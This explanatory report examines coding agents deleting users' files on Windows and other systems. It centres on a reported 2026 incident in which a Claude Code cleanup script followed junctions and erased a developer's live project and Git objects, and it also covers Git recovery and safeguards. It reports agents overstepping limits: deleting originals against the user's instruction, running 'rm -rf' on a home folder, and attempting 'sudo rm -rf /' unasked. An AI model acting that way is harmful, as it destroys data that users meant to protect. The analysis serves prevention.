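Claude Code itself could delete files through a junction until July 2026. The bug was in its code for removing Git worktrees, which let several sessions edit the same repository without overwriting each other's changes. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, Claude Code puts worktrees in `.claude/worktrees/` inside the repository by default.

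Claude Code sometimes removes worktrees without being asked. When an interactive session ends, it removes the worktree if the session has no name and it finds no changed files, untracked files or new commits there. It also removes the temporary worktrees of subagents, which are agents that handle parts of a task, when they finish without making changes. A periodic sweep removes older ones.

Before version 2.1.205, such a removal could delete files outside the worktree on Windows. Anthropic's release notes describe the trigger as a junction or a symbolic link to a folder inside the worktree. The documentation is narrower and refers to a link "nested in a subdirectory". Take a repository in `C:\live` with a worktree called `test`:

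```
C:\live
    data
        prices.csv
    .claude\worktrees\test
        packages
            app
                data  ->  junction to C:\live\data
```

To remove `test`, Claude Code has to empty `packages`, then `app`, and then handle the junction `data`. It should remove only the junction itself. Before the fix, it could instead delete `C:\live\data`, including `prices.csv`, although that folder belongs to the main copy of the project. The earlier check for unsaved work might not have prevented this, because it covers only the worktree, and `C:\live\data` is outside it.

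Anthropic doesn't explain why the depth of the link mattered. The old code may have checked for links only at the top level of the worktree, then recursively deleted each ordinary folder without checking for links inside it. If so, a junction placed directly in `test` would have been safe, unlike the one under `packages\app`.

Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (9 July 2026) lists the correction among the key fixes in the new version. Claude Code now deletes only the link and keeps the folder it leads to. Of all the cases before September, this one has the clearest connection to junctions, because Anthropic identified the trigger and changed the code. It is unclear from the release notes whether any users lost files.

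The fix has no effect on scripts that the model writes. Claude Code runs a built-in routine when it removes a worktree. A cleanup script that the model writes during a session instead calls the delete functions of Python, PowerShell or whatever language the model has chosen.

Suppose a developer installs version 2.1.205 and asks Claude to rebuild `C:\mirror`, which is not a Git worktree. The model might write a script that calls `shutil.rmtree`, which leaves `C:\live` intact in current versions of Python. It might instead write one that deletes each file `os.walk` finds, which empties `C:\live`. Updating Claude Code makes no difference to either script, because the update doesn't retrain the model.

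To make the scripts safer, Anthropic would have to change the model's training or instructions, or have Claude Code check what a script is about to delete. Checking is harder than repairing one routine because the text of a script doesn't show that `C:\mirror\data` is a junction. Claude Code would have to look at the disk as well.

Claude Code's separate checks for worktree sessions have the same limitation. They are supposed to keep a session from changing the main copy of the project, and they block direct edits to files there. But for PowerShell commands, according to the worktree documentation, Claude Code checks only the working directory, the folder where the command starts. A script that starts in `C:\live\.claude\worktrees\test` would pass this check even if it then deleted files in `C:\live\data` through a junction.

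### Windows support in agents and models

Coding agents have supported Windows less completely than Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS. Claude Code originally ran its commands on Windows through Git Bash, a version of the Unix shell Bash that comes with Git for Windows. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) announced a tool that runs PowerShell commands directly, so that Claude could use Windows paths without translating them for Git Bash. The tool arrived in version 2.1.84 as a preview that users had to switch on.

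Anthropic's *Tools reference* says the tool is now on by default for most Windows users, but still lists preview limitations, including the lack of a sandbox on Windows. Basic faults also persisted after the worktree fix. Before version 2.1.214, for example, PowerShell 5.1 saved redirected output in a different text encoding from the one many programs expect, and accented letters could reach another program as question marks. Such errors can garble file names passed between programs, though they don't delete files by themselves.

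Claude Code uses PowerShell 7 if it finds it and version 5.1 otherwise. `Remove-Item` reportedly treats links differently in different versions, so the same command from the model may behave differently on two Windows machines.

Laboratories also began training models for Windows fairly late. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) calls that model the first the company had trained to operate in Windows environments. A month later, OpenAI described its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "much more effective and reliable" at coding work on Windows. Users attributed most of the Codex deletions of March 2026 to the newer models GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. If those models issued the commands, training for Windows had not been enough to prevent the deletions. The two announcements don't mention deletion or junctions, so they give no reason to expect the training to prevent them.

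Two benchmarks compare models on Linux and Windows. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, built from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub. An agent has to change a project's code so that failing tests pass. The Linux tasks cover six groups of programming languages. For Windows, the researchers started with 600 Windows-specific issues and ended up with 65 usable tasks. The Linux figures below are for an agent program called SWE-agent. It did not support the researchers' Windows test environments, so they wrote a similar program, Win-agent, for the Windows tasks.

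| Model | Solved on Linux | Solved on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Five of the six models did worse on Windows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, which contradicts the paper's statement that the success rate dropped for every model. There were so few Windows tasks that three percentage points amount to about two tasks. The tasks also differed between the two systems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of Windows.

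On Windows, agents more often failed to run the project's code or reproduce the reported problem, and less often wrote a wrong solution. Li and colleagues consider many of the Windows tasks relatively easy to program, such as converting a path from Unix to Windows format. The agents therefore struggled mostly with operating the system through commands, a skill that deleting a test folder also requires.

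*OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents transfer software between Linux and Windows. The researchers took projects that run on both, removed the code for one system, and asked the agent to restore it. A solution counted only if the project then passed its tests on both systems. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the 91 tasks that required new Linux code, solving 26.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the 49 that required new Windows code, solving 20.4%.

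The gap is larger when counting only results on the system the agent was writing code for. The best agents got 54.9% of the Linux tasks working on Linux, compared with 26.5% of the Windows tasks on Windows. Many of the Linux solutions then failed the full test because the project no longer passed its tests on Windows. Among tasks involving file paths, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to get 45% working on Linux and 78% working on Windows.

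Jin and colleagues warn that these differences reflect a mix of task difficulty, model ability and the agent programs the models ran in. Claude Code, for instance, can plan tasks and delegate work to subagents, while Win-agent can do neither. Many of the same people built both benchmarks and used Win-agent in both, so the second result is not fully independent of the first. The researchers cite recent deletions of user data on Windows as a reason to train and test agents more on that system, but neither benchmark has a task that requires an agent to delete a folder safely.

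The models tested were generally less successful at Windows tasks, partly because they had trouble running things correctly. This doesn't establish that better knowledge of Windows would have prevented any particular deletion, since a model that can explain what a junction is may still write a cleanup script that doesn't check for one.

### Deletions on macOS and Linux

Agents have also deleted personal files on systems without PowerShell's quoting problem or Windows junctions. In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. According to Docker, a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, Claude Code ran this command:

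```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

On Unix-like systems, `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three names are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is the user's home folder, so the command also deleted the user's personal files. The error was in the command as written, whereas Cursor's commands named the right folder but the shells changed their meaning.

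The evidence for Linux is weaker. A participant in the Codex thread cites two reports from 2025. In the first, from September, an OpenAI model tried, without being asked, to run `sudo rm -rf /`, a command that uses administrator rights to try to delete everything on a Linux or macOS machine. In the second, from October, Codex deleted 6 GB of unrelated files. The post gives no operating system for either incident and describes the first only as an attempt, so neither is a confirmed case of a Linux user losing a home folder.

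No one has published how often agents delete the wrong files on each operating system. Forum posts can't supply that figure, because people write them after a loss and nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. A large number of Windows reports could mean that agents make more mistakes there, that more people use them there, or that the same mistake does more damage. Cursor's staff note, for example, that its commands have no sandbox on Windows. To compare the systems, developers of coding agents would have to count the recursive deletes their products run on each one, and how many of those removed files outside the intended folder.

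## How the cleanup script reached the original files in September 2026

The September deletion happened while Claude Code was repairing software that a developer used to analyse historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian press account, the developer asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair the copies, test the result and leave the original working environment unchanged. The first ten of the eleven jobs went well.

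The eleventh job was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of some of the project's files where Claude Code could apply and test repairs without disturbing the live project. Antipov says a script for updating the mirror already existed. Claude Code found that this script could not refresh the mirror in place, and wrote a replacement to delete the old copy. Antipov doesn't explain why the existing script could not refresh the mirror.

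The change of method added a danger because a script that deletes a copy has to deal with every item inside it, and this mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the developer's working files. A script that refreshes a copy in place typically copies over only what differs from the original, so it can leave any junctions where they are. The ten successful jobs were a poor guide to the eleventh because, if they involved only editing and testing copies, none of them needed a recursive delete.

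The replacement script ran for 103 seconds, and its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. The agent then wrote to the developer, in translation, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

By then the script had already finished, as Antipov points out, so the warning came too late to save any files. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), another Ukrainian account, opens with the assistant stopping work and confessing, which could suggest that it interrupted the deletion. Antipov's order of events fits better with how Claude Code works, because the model normally reads a command's result only after the command ends. The press accounts don't explain how the agent discovered the damage. It may have noticed that the total in the log was more than seven times the number of files in the old mirror, or it may have found files missing when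 it tried to continue.

Fadilpašić (2026) calls the message an apology in the headline of *'I broke something'*. The other accounts quote only a warning and an admission, though the full message may have been longer.

### Counting the lost files

The log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer subtracted the 7,332 files in the old mirror, which the script was supposed to delete, and calculated that it had deleted 48,218 files from the live project.

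| Files | Number | Share of deletions | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the script's log | 55,550 | 100% | 539 |
| Belonging to the old mirror | 7,332 | 13% | 71 |
| Attributed to the live project | 48,218 | 87% | 468 |

The script deleted about 540 files a second. A language model cannot choose files that fast, which supports Antipov's description of a script that ran from start to finish by itself. InternetUA, 24 Канал and SC Media UK say the agent went through the junctions and deleted the files, which is reasonable shorthand because the model wrote the script and started it.

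If the script had deleted only the mirror's own files at the same average rate, it would have finished in about 14 seconds. A developer who became suspicious and stopped it after half a minute would already have lost about 16,000 files. Nobody has published the order of the deletions, so the number of originals among those 16,000 is unknown.

The figure of 48,218 comes from subtracting one number from another, so it is only as accurate as those two numbers. If the log included failed attempts, where Windows refused to delete a file, the live project lost fewer files. If some of the junctions led to folders outside the live project, the figure includes files from those folders too. Two junctions leading to the same folder would not normally inflate the total, because the script would empty the folder through the first and there would be nothing left to delete through the second.

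InternetUA calls all 48,218 "working files", which probably overstates the loss of code and data. According to Antipov, the deletion also reached the project's `.git` folder, where Git keeps its own files, often thousands of them. The total in the log presumably includes those files. The accounts don't break the total down, so it's unclear how many of the files the developer had written or collected. For the deletion to reach `.git`, at least one of the junctions must have led to that folder, to a folder inside it or to a folder that contained it.

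There were 614 junctions, but the script could have emptied more or fewer than 614 folders, because several junctions can share a target and a single target can contain hundreds of subfolders. InternetUA's introduction nevertheless refers to data deleted from 614 of the user's folders. The script deleted an average of about 79 original files per junction, but a few junctions to large data folders could account for most of the deleted files.

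### How a path in the mirror led to an original file

According to the developer's analysis, the script did not delete the junctions themselves but entered the folders beneath them and erased the contents. A small version of the project shows what this means. The names are invented, because the reports don't give the real ones:

```
C:\live
    loader.py
    history
        2024
            january.csv
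            february.csv
C:\mirror
    loader.py
    history  ->  junction to C:\live\history
```

The mirror has its own copy of `loader.py`, a program that Claude Code might need to repair. It has no copy of the price history, which is large and which the repairs don't change, so a junction leads to the original folder. A script that deletes every file it can find under `C:\mirror` deletes three:

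| Path the script used | Resolved path | What the script deleted |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\mirror\loader.py` | `C:\mirror\loader.py` | the copy |
| `C:\mirror\history\2024\january.csv` | `C:\live\history\2024\january.csv` | the original |
| `C:\mirror\history\2024\february.csv` | `C:\live\history\2024\february.csv` | the original |

Every path in the left-hand column begins with `C:\mirror`. The folder `2024` looks ordinary because it has no reparse point of its own. The only sign of redirection is on its parent folder, `history`.

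After the run, `C:\live\loader.py` is still there because the mirror had a separate copy of it. The folder `C:\live\history\2024` is also still there, but it is empty. The junction `history` still leads to it, so a developer who opened the folder through either path would see that the files were missing.

The surviving junctions would have helped anyone investigating the loss work out which deleted files were originals. A log that lists only paths under `C:\mirror` doesn't show this, but while the junction exists, a person can look up its target and replace `C:\mirror\history` with `C:\live\history` in each line. If the script had also removed the junctions, the investigator would have needed another record of where they led. The developer may have used the junctions to separate the 7,332 files from the rest, but the press accounts don't describe the method.

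### The instruction to leave the originals alone

InternetUA and 24 Канал report that the developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. 24 Канал calls the instruction clear. Both outlets took their details from Fadilpašić's article, so they don't confirm each other. Antipov mentions only a request to update the mirror.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". That article appeared on 16 November, about seven weeks after the others, and gives no source for the wording. This may be a paraphrase that somebody later turned into a quotation. The evidence is good enough to say that the developer reportedly gave such an instruction, but not to analyse its exact words.

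According to InternetUA, the instruction covered the whole series of repairs. It did not forbid deleting the mirror, which was itself a copy, and the eleventh job required replacing the old copy. A script that deleted everything under `C:\mirror` would have looked consistent with the instruction. It would not need to mention `C:\live`, so someone reading it to check whether it touched the originals could easily have approved it.

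The developer's instruction was about files, but a script like this one works with paths. With junctions in the mirror, the script can use only permitted paths and still delete files that the developer wanted to protect.

Cross explains the deletion slightly differently, writing that the junctions led Claude to treat the original files as "fair game", which suggests that the model considered the originals and decided it could delete them. On Antipov's account, a faulty script could have deleted them without the model ever considering them. A record of the session, including the model's reasoning before it ran the script, might settle the question, but the press accounts don't reproduce one. An ordinary programming error is the simpler explanation and fits everything they report.

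### What the coding error may have been

Antipov gives the fullest description of the script but does not include its text or name its programming language, so any account of the faulty lines is a reconstruction. The developer found that the script both entered the junctions and left them in place, which narrows the possibilities because many recursive deletes do only one of these things or neither.

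| Possible method | Enters a junction | Leaves the junction in place |
|---|---|---|
| The simple recursive delete, `naive_delete` | yes | no |
| Python `shutil.rmtree` before version 3.8 | yes | no |
| Python `shutil.rmtree` from version 3.8 | no | no |
| Command Prompt `rmdir /s /q` | no | no |
| Command Prompt `del /s` | reports conflict | yes |
| A Python loop that uses `os.walk` and deletes only files | yes | yes |
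| A full listing that skips the junctions themselves | yes, if the listing follows junctions | yes |

The simple recursive delete matches the first observation but not the second, because it removes each junction after emptying the target. It could still be the cause, but only if something stopped it from removing the junctions, such as another program using the folder. The same is true of older versions of `shutil.rmtree`. `rmdir /s /q` and current versions of `shutil.rmtree` should have left the live project alone.

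The loop with `os.walk` fits both observations. It could look like this:

```
count = 0
for each folder that os.walk finds under C:\mirror:
    for each file in that folder:
        delete the file
        add 1 to count
```

Since `os.walk` enters junctions, the loop deletes the files behind them, but it deletes no folders, so the junctions survive. The loop also counts the files it deletes, which would explain why the developer had an exact total. `shutil.rmtree` and `rmdir /s /q` don't report how many files they delete, so a script that used them would have had to count the files separately. A script like this would normally remove the empty folders in a later step. If this one had such a step, it either failed or skipped the junctions.

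Another possible script does check for junctions, but in the wrong place:

```
items = a list of everything under C:\mirror, at every level
for each item in items:
    if item has a reparse point:
        leave it alone
    else if item is a file:
        delete it
```

The mistake is that the script makes the whole list before checking any item for a reparse point. If the function that makes the list follows junctions, the list includes `C:\mirror\history`, `C:\mirror\history\2024` and both data files. The script finds the reparse point on `history` and skips it, but the items below it are separate entries in the list, so they are not skipped. When the script reaches `january.csv`, it finds no reparse point and deletes the file. To protect these items, the script would have to check each directory for a reparse point while making the list, and not list the contents of any directory that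 has one.

This second script closely matches the wording of the developer's analysis, because it leaves junctions alone on purpose but deletes what is under them. The `os.walk` loop has the same result by accident. The evidence doesn't strongly favour either script, and one written in PowerShell or another language could have made an equivalent mistake.

SC Media UK's explanation, that the agent mistook the junctions for real folders, would be accurate for the `os.walk` loop, which doesn't test for junctions. In the second script, the model would have known that the mirror contained junctions and tried to handle them, but misunderstood what it had to protect. A reminder that junctions exist might have prevented the first error, but probably not the second.

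The links were more likely junctions than symbolic links, since Antipov, 24 Канал and SC Media UK all specify junctions. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report on the site Developpez.com, also attributes the deletion to a script error but refers to "symbolic links", a term people often use loosely for any link to a folder. True symbolic links would rule out the `os.walk` loop with its default settings, which don't follow them.

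### How reliable the reports are

All the accounts go back to one developer's post on Reddit, a discussion site. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September, described the post as already deleted. InternetUA reports that the post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. If Fadilpašić counted the replies shortly before publishing, the post would date from around 22 September.

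| Date in 2026 | Report | Apparent basis | Main details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | TechRadar | Reddit post | 48,218 files, 103 seconds |
| 26 September | Antipov | Reddit post | the replacement script, the log, the developer's analysis |
| 27 September | Fadilpašić | Reddit post and replies | source for the two Ukrainian accounts |
| 28 September | 24 Канал | Fadilpašić | the instruction, eleven jobs |
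| 28 September | SC Media UK | TechRadar | junctions treated as real folders |
| 29 September | InternetUA | Fadilpašić, through the Ukrainian outlet zn.ua | the instruction, eleven jobs, the purpose of the mirror |
| 16 November | Cross | not stated | quoted wording of the instruction |

All seven reports therefore rely on one witness, so their agreement on a number doesn't show that anyone checked it. TechRadar's headline says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files, but the article presents the deletion as fact. Antipov is more careful, attributing the figures to the developer and noting that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. According to Cross, it was still unconfirmed in November.

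The post's removal is a weak reason to disbelieve it. InternetUA suggests that it was removed because it included a photograph of a screen, which is plausible but apparently a guess. The accounts don't report that the developer withdrew the story.

Several things make the story credible. Ordinary programs have destroyed files in the same way for more than twenty years. The detail that the junctions survived fits particular kinds of script, and someone inventing the story would have had little reason to add it. The developer also admitted to having no up-to-date copy of the project in a remote repository, and many people replying on Reddit criticised them for it.

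The exact figures, including 48,218, deserve less confidence than the mechanism because they are harder to assess. One of them is the difference between the other two, so they would add up even if they were wrong. To check them, somebody else would need the script, its log and a list of the files in the live project before the run.

Antipov, InternetUA, 24 Канал, SC Media UK and Cross also don't name the Claude model, so the case can't show whether a newer or more capable model would have written a safer script. They don't give the version of Claude Code either, but this matters less because the July worktree fix did not affect scripts written by the model.

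These five accounts also don't include the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions Claude Code can take without asking. If Claude Code asked for approval before running the script, the developer gave it and could have read the script first. If the developer had turned off approval requests, the script may have run without anyone seeing it. The accounts quote no response from Anthropic, which might have been able to answer some of these questions from its records.

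## The damage to the Git repository

A developer who loses working files can normally restore the committed ones from the project's `.git` folder, as one victim of the Blender bug did. The September script also deleted files from the `.git` folder in the same run.

According to SC Media UK, the incident corrupted the object database and made the file history unrecoverable. Antipov reports damage to the local history but does not say it was unrecoverable. InternetUA reports that Git's index, a list of the project's tracked files, survived, but the stored copies of the files and their history were gone. Git could still show thousands of file names, but not the files' contents. 24 Канал reports the same and adds that nobody could restore the contents.

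These accounts don't list which Git objects survived or which recovery steps the developer tried, so "unrecoverable" could mean that a thorough attempt failed or only that Git's everyday commands stopped working. "Corrupted" could just mean that files were deleted, since a repository with missing objects is corrupt even if every remaining file is undamaged.

### What the .git folder contains

Git stores a project's history as objects. A blob contains the contents of one file, but not its name. A tree represents a folder and lists the names in it, each with the ID of a blob or another tree. A commit contains the ID of the tree for the project's top folder, the ID of the previous commit, and the author, date and message.

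Git calculates each object's ID from its contents, so two identical files have the same ID and Git stores their contents only once. If a file doesn't change between two commits, both commits lead to the same blob.

| Part of `.git` | What it holds | If only this part is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loose objects, in `objects` | one compressed object per file | every version that uses a lost object is incomplete |
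| Packfiles, in `objects\pack` | many objects in one file | all the objects in the lost packfile are gone, unless Git has other copies |
| References, in `refs` and `packed-refs` | branch and tag names, with the IDs they point to | the developer can find the commits and name them again |
| `HEAD` | usually the name of the current branch | the developer can retype one line |
| `index` | the path and blob ID of each tracked file | Git can rebuild it from the latest commit |
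| Reflog, in `logs` | the commits that each branch pointed to earlier | file contents are safe, but old commits are harder to find |

Git could still list thousands of file names after the deletion because `git ls-files` reads them from the index without opening any blobs. To restore one of those files, Git has to read its blob.

*claude code ate my repo* describes the reverse case, in which a repository lost its index but kept its commits. A script that ran after each edit then added one file, so Git created a new index containing only that file. Another automatic script committed the result, which Git recorded as 875 deleted files and one modified file. The previous commit still contained all 876 files.

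### How one missing object affects three commits

Take a small project with two files, `loader.py` and `pricing\model.py`. The developer commits both, then changes `loader.py` and commits again, then does the same once more. `model.py` never changes. Git now has eleven objects:

```
commit C1 -> tree T1 -> loader.py: blob L1
                        pricing:   tree P -> model.py: blob M

commit C2 -> tree T2 -> loader.py: blob L2
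                        pricing:   tree P -> model.py: blob M

commit C3 -> tree T3 -> loader.py: blob L3
                        pricing:   tree P -> model.py: blob M
```

C3 also contains the ID of C2, and C2 contains the ID of C1. Tree `P` and blob `M` appear three times in the diagram, but Git stores each of them once.

| Missing object | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `L2` | complete | `loader.py` lost | complete |
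| `M` | `model.py` lost | `model.py` lost | `model.py` lost |
| `P` | `pricing` unreadable | `pricing` unreadable | `pricing` unreadable |
| `C2` | files intact, but cut off from version 3 | files intact, but without their commit | complete |

Losing a single blob does the most damage to files that rarely change. Losing `L2` removes one version of one file, but losing `M` removes `model.py` from the whole history. In a real project, thousands of commits can share a single blob.

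Losing a packfile is usually much worse. Git periodically combines loose objects into packfiles to save space, and a newly cloned repository often has nearly all its history in one. If the eleven objects are in a single packfile, deleting that file destroys all three versions. Damage to one object in a packfile can also make others unreadable, because Git often stores one version of a file in full and other versions as differences from it.

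The number of files deleted from `.git` is a poor measure of the damage, because one packfile can hold as much history as ten thousand loose objects.

### Why the index may have survived

Git on Windows marks its loose objects and packfiles as read-only, and Windows normally won't delete a read-only file. The Command Prompt's `del` needs `/f` to delete one, PowerShell's `Remove-Item` needs `-Force`, and Python's `os.remove` normally fails with an error. The index and `HEAD` aren't read-only, so a cleanup script that ignored errors would tend to delete the index and leave the objects.

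InternetUA describes the opposite result, so the read-only mark probably doesn't explain why the index survived. If the account is accurate, the script must have deleted files despite the mark. It could have used an option such as `-Force`, cleared the mark before each deletion, or been written in a language whose standard delete function clears the mark automatically, as those of Node.js and Go do. A Python loop that used `os.walk` with a plain `os.remove` could not have deleted the read-only files.

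The position of the junctions is a likelier explanation, though this too is an inference. Suppose the mirror had its own `.git` folder, with copies of the small files and a junction in place of the large folder:

```
C:\mirror\.git
    HEAD
    index
    objects  ->  junction to C:\live\.git\objects
```

A script that deleted every file it could reach under `C:\mirror` would delete the mirror's copy of the index and, through a junction, the live project's objects, but it couldn't reach the original index at `C:\live\.git\index`. If a junction had led to the whole `.git` folder, the script could have deleted the original index as well. `HEAD` probably survived too, or the developer recreated it, because Git doesn't recognise a folder as a repository without that file.

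### What Git can detect and rebuild

The command `git fsck` checks a repository for damage. It recalculates the ID of each object it reads, so it can detect altered contents. It also follows the links from the references, the index and the reflog, and reports any object that should exist but doesn't. It labels objects that exist but have nothing linking to them as "dangling".

In the example, `git fsck` would report the ID of a missing `M`, but it could not recreate the file because nobody can work out the contents from the ID. If the developer had an identical copy of `model.py` anywhere, `git hash-object -w` would store it again under the same ID, and all three versions would be complete.

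In the September case, the developer could have rebuilt the blobs for current file versions from any original files that the script could not reach through a junction. Earlier versions have different contents, so each would have needed its own surviving copy.

The index can help replace missing trees. If `P` is gone but the blobs survive, the index still has the path `pricing/model.py` and the ID of `M`, from which `git write-tree` can recreate `P` with its original ID. This works only for folders whose contents match the index, so it would not restore an earlier version of a folder that had since changed.

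Lost branch names are easier to restore than missing commits. If the commits survive, `git fsck` can find the latest one, and the developer can create a new branch there. Rebuilding a missing commit with the same ID requires its exact author, times and message, as well as the tree and the previous commit. The reflog has some of these details.

All of these repairs depend on surviving objects or identical copies of lost files. If the script emptied the whole `objects` folder, the index was only a list of file names and object IDs. The developer could have put the remaining working files into a new repository, but its history would have started from that day.

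### What a remote would have restored

A remote has its own object database, so deleting the local one doesn't affect it. Cloning the remote into a new folder restores every commit on its branches, along with the trees and blobs those commits reference. The clone won't contain objects the developer never pushed.

*Git is teh SUCK*, a programmer's blog post, describes two repositories that failed on the same day. The programmer replaced the first, which was corrupted, by cloning it again without losing anything. The second contained about ten unpushed commits. Its working files were intact, but cloning would not have restored the history of those commits.

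The September developer admitted having no current copy on a remote, but may have had an outdated one. If so, the developer could have recovered the history up to the last push. SC Media UK mentions a "lack of remote backups", which suggests there was none, but that phrase summarises criticism from Reddit users, who may not have known.

How much Git could have restored also depends on what the developer had done with each file:

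| File | Copies before the deletion | Recovery after losing the working file and all local objects |
|---|---|---|
| Committed and pushed | working folder, local `.git`, remote | the remote restores the pushed versions |
| Committed but not pushed | working folder, local `.git` | Git has no copy left |
| Never tracked by Git | working folder | Git never had a copy |

A file can also belong to more than one of these rows. If the developer pushed `loader.py` on Monday and edited it on Tuesday, they could restore only Monday's version from the remote.

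When the object database survives, even unpushed commits are safe. A Cursor user describes such a case in a forum report also titled *CRITICAL BUG*. More than 75 files disappeared from the disk of a remote machine, but all the commits were still there, both locally and on GitHub, a service for hosting remotes. Git can write missing files like these back to the disk with `git restore`.

Large data files are often untracked. Git keeps every committed version, so a repository with frequently updated data grows quickly, and GitHub rejects files larger than 100 MB. Developers commonly list data folders in a file called `.gitignore`, which tells Git not to track them. The September developer may have done this with the stock-options data.

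The Reddit users' advice to push regularly to GitHub was therefore sound for the code, but it might not have saved the data. InternetUA's figures weakly suggest that many of the lost files were untracked, because Git could list "thousands" of names while 48,218 files were lost. But the total of 48,218 probably includes Git's own files, and "thousands" is too vague for an estimate. The developer may have been able to download some of the market data again, which would not be possible for original code.

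### Recovery outside Git

InternetUA reports that some Reddit users suggested undelete programs or Windows shadow copies, which are earlier snapshots of a drive. A snapshot from before the deletion could have restored both the object database and the untracked data, but the accounts don't establish whether one existed.

Undelete programs work because Windows doesn't immediately overwrite a deleted file. It marks the space as free, and the contents remain until something else uses that space. Recovery is less reliable on solid-state drives because Windows uses a command called TRIM to identify the space that deleted files no longer need, and the drive can then erase it. The CyberSec Guru describes another deletion by Claude Code after which recovery programs could still list the file names, but the contents came back as zeros.

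Files can be corrupted even when a program appears to recover them. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the Codex user who lost 240 GB tried four recovery tools, and every recovered file was corrupted except those ending in `.json` or `.txt`. One possible reason is that NTFS keeps very small files inside its file table, where TRIM doesn't erase them. If so, an undelete program might recover some small loose objects from a Git repository but not a large packfile. The developer could then use `git fsck` to check the recovered objects for damage.

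Lost files may also be recoverable from Claude Code's session logs. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a developer who lost commits after a command rewrote the repository's history and cleared out unused objects. The logs included the text of files that Claude had written, edited or read. After guiding the agent through them for a few hours, the developer recovered most of the files in full, but not the Git history.

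The same method might have recovered some of the September code, since Claude Code had already completed ten repair jobs on the project. Claude Code keeps its session logs in the user's home folder by default, so a deletion limited to the project would have missed them. The logs would not have helped recover data files Claude had never opened, or the parts of long files it had not read.

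## What could have prevented the loss, and what has changed since

Many Reddit users blamed the developer for the September loss. According to SC Media UK, they criticised the lack of remote backups and said developers should use services such as GitHub before letting AI work on production code. Fadilpašić sums up the reaction as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for suffering the consequences of one's own recklessness.

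The best argument for this view is that a backup protects files however they are lost, whether to a faulty script, a failed disk or a thief. Backups also cost little, and only the developer knows which files cannot be replaced. Even if agents handled junctions better, it would still be unsafe to give one the only copy of a project, because it could also delete the wrong ordinary folder.

Others think that a tool that writes and runs its own deletion scripts needs safer defaults. Antipov leans towards this view, pointing out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox did not work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. But Antipov also says that a separate backup and a check of delete commands are necessary. OpenAI's Codex follows the principle of safer defaults by turning on its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. OpenAI tells users in its documentation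 that they are trusting "enforced limits" and not just the agent's intentions.

A safe default protects people who have never heard of junctions and who often hear advice about backups only after losing files. The developer in the September incident had reportedly told Claude Code to leave the originals alone, and had little reason to expect that deleting a copy would affect them.

The developer could not undo the deletion without a backup, but the missing backup did not cause the script to delete the originals. The criticism on Reddit is fair, but it is not a reason to reject safer defaults.

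### Ten safeguards applied to this case

The table assumes that the mirror was in `C:\mirror`, the originals were in `C:\live`, and the script deleted every file it could reach from the mirror.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to leave the originals alone | none | the developer reportedly gave one |
| Approval of the command that starts the script | probably none | the developer would have had to spot the error in the script |
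| Dry run that lists resolved paths | prevention | somebody reads the result before the real run |
| Rule that refuses paths resolving outside the mirror | prevention | the script checks every file |
| Renaming the old mirror | prevention at that point | whoever deletes the renamed folder later does so safely |
| Separate Windows account | prevention | the account cannot delete the originals |
| Sandbox | prevention | the originals are outside the folders it can change |
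| Virtual machine | prevention | it has no writable access to the originals |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | almost none | they don't cover deletions by a script |
| Offline backup | recovery only | the backup is recent |

### Instructions and approvals

A more specific instruction might have worked better, such as "`C:\mirror` contains junctions, so remove each one with `rmdir` before deleting anything else". But the developer would have had to know about the danger, and the model would still have had to write a correct script.

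Approval requests have a different weakness. Suppose Claude Code had asked for permission to run this command:

```
python rebuild_mirror.py
```

The command names a script but doesn't show what the script deletes. Even a developer who opened the script could easily miss the error unless they knew that the mirror contained junctions and that `os.walk` enters them. After ten successful jobs, many people would approve the eleventh without checking it. OpenAI gives "approval fatigue" as one reason for using a sandbox.

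Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, an automatic check of whether an action is safe. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, a release note from June 2026, describes an optional setting that sends every Bash and PowerShell command to the classifier. Without this setting, the classifier receives only commands that match patterns for running arbitrary code. Starting a Python script probably matches those patterns anyway. To stop the September script, the classifier would have needed both the script's text and information about the junctions on the disk.

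Version 2.1.205, which Classmethod dates to 8 July, added a narrower check alongside the worktree fix. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode now asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable that it can't resolve from context. Here is an example of the danger:

```
rm -rf "$OLD_MIRROR"/*
```

If `OLD_MIRROR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the system. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) describes the rule as protection against commands with unresolved variables.

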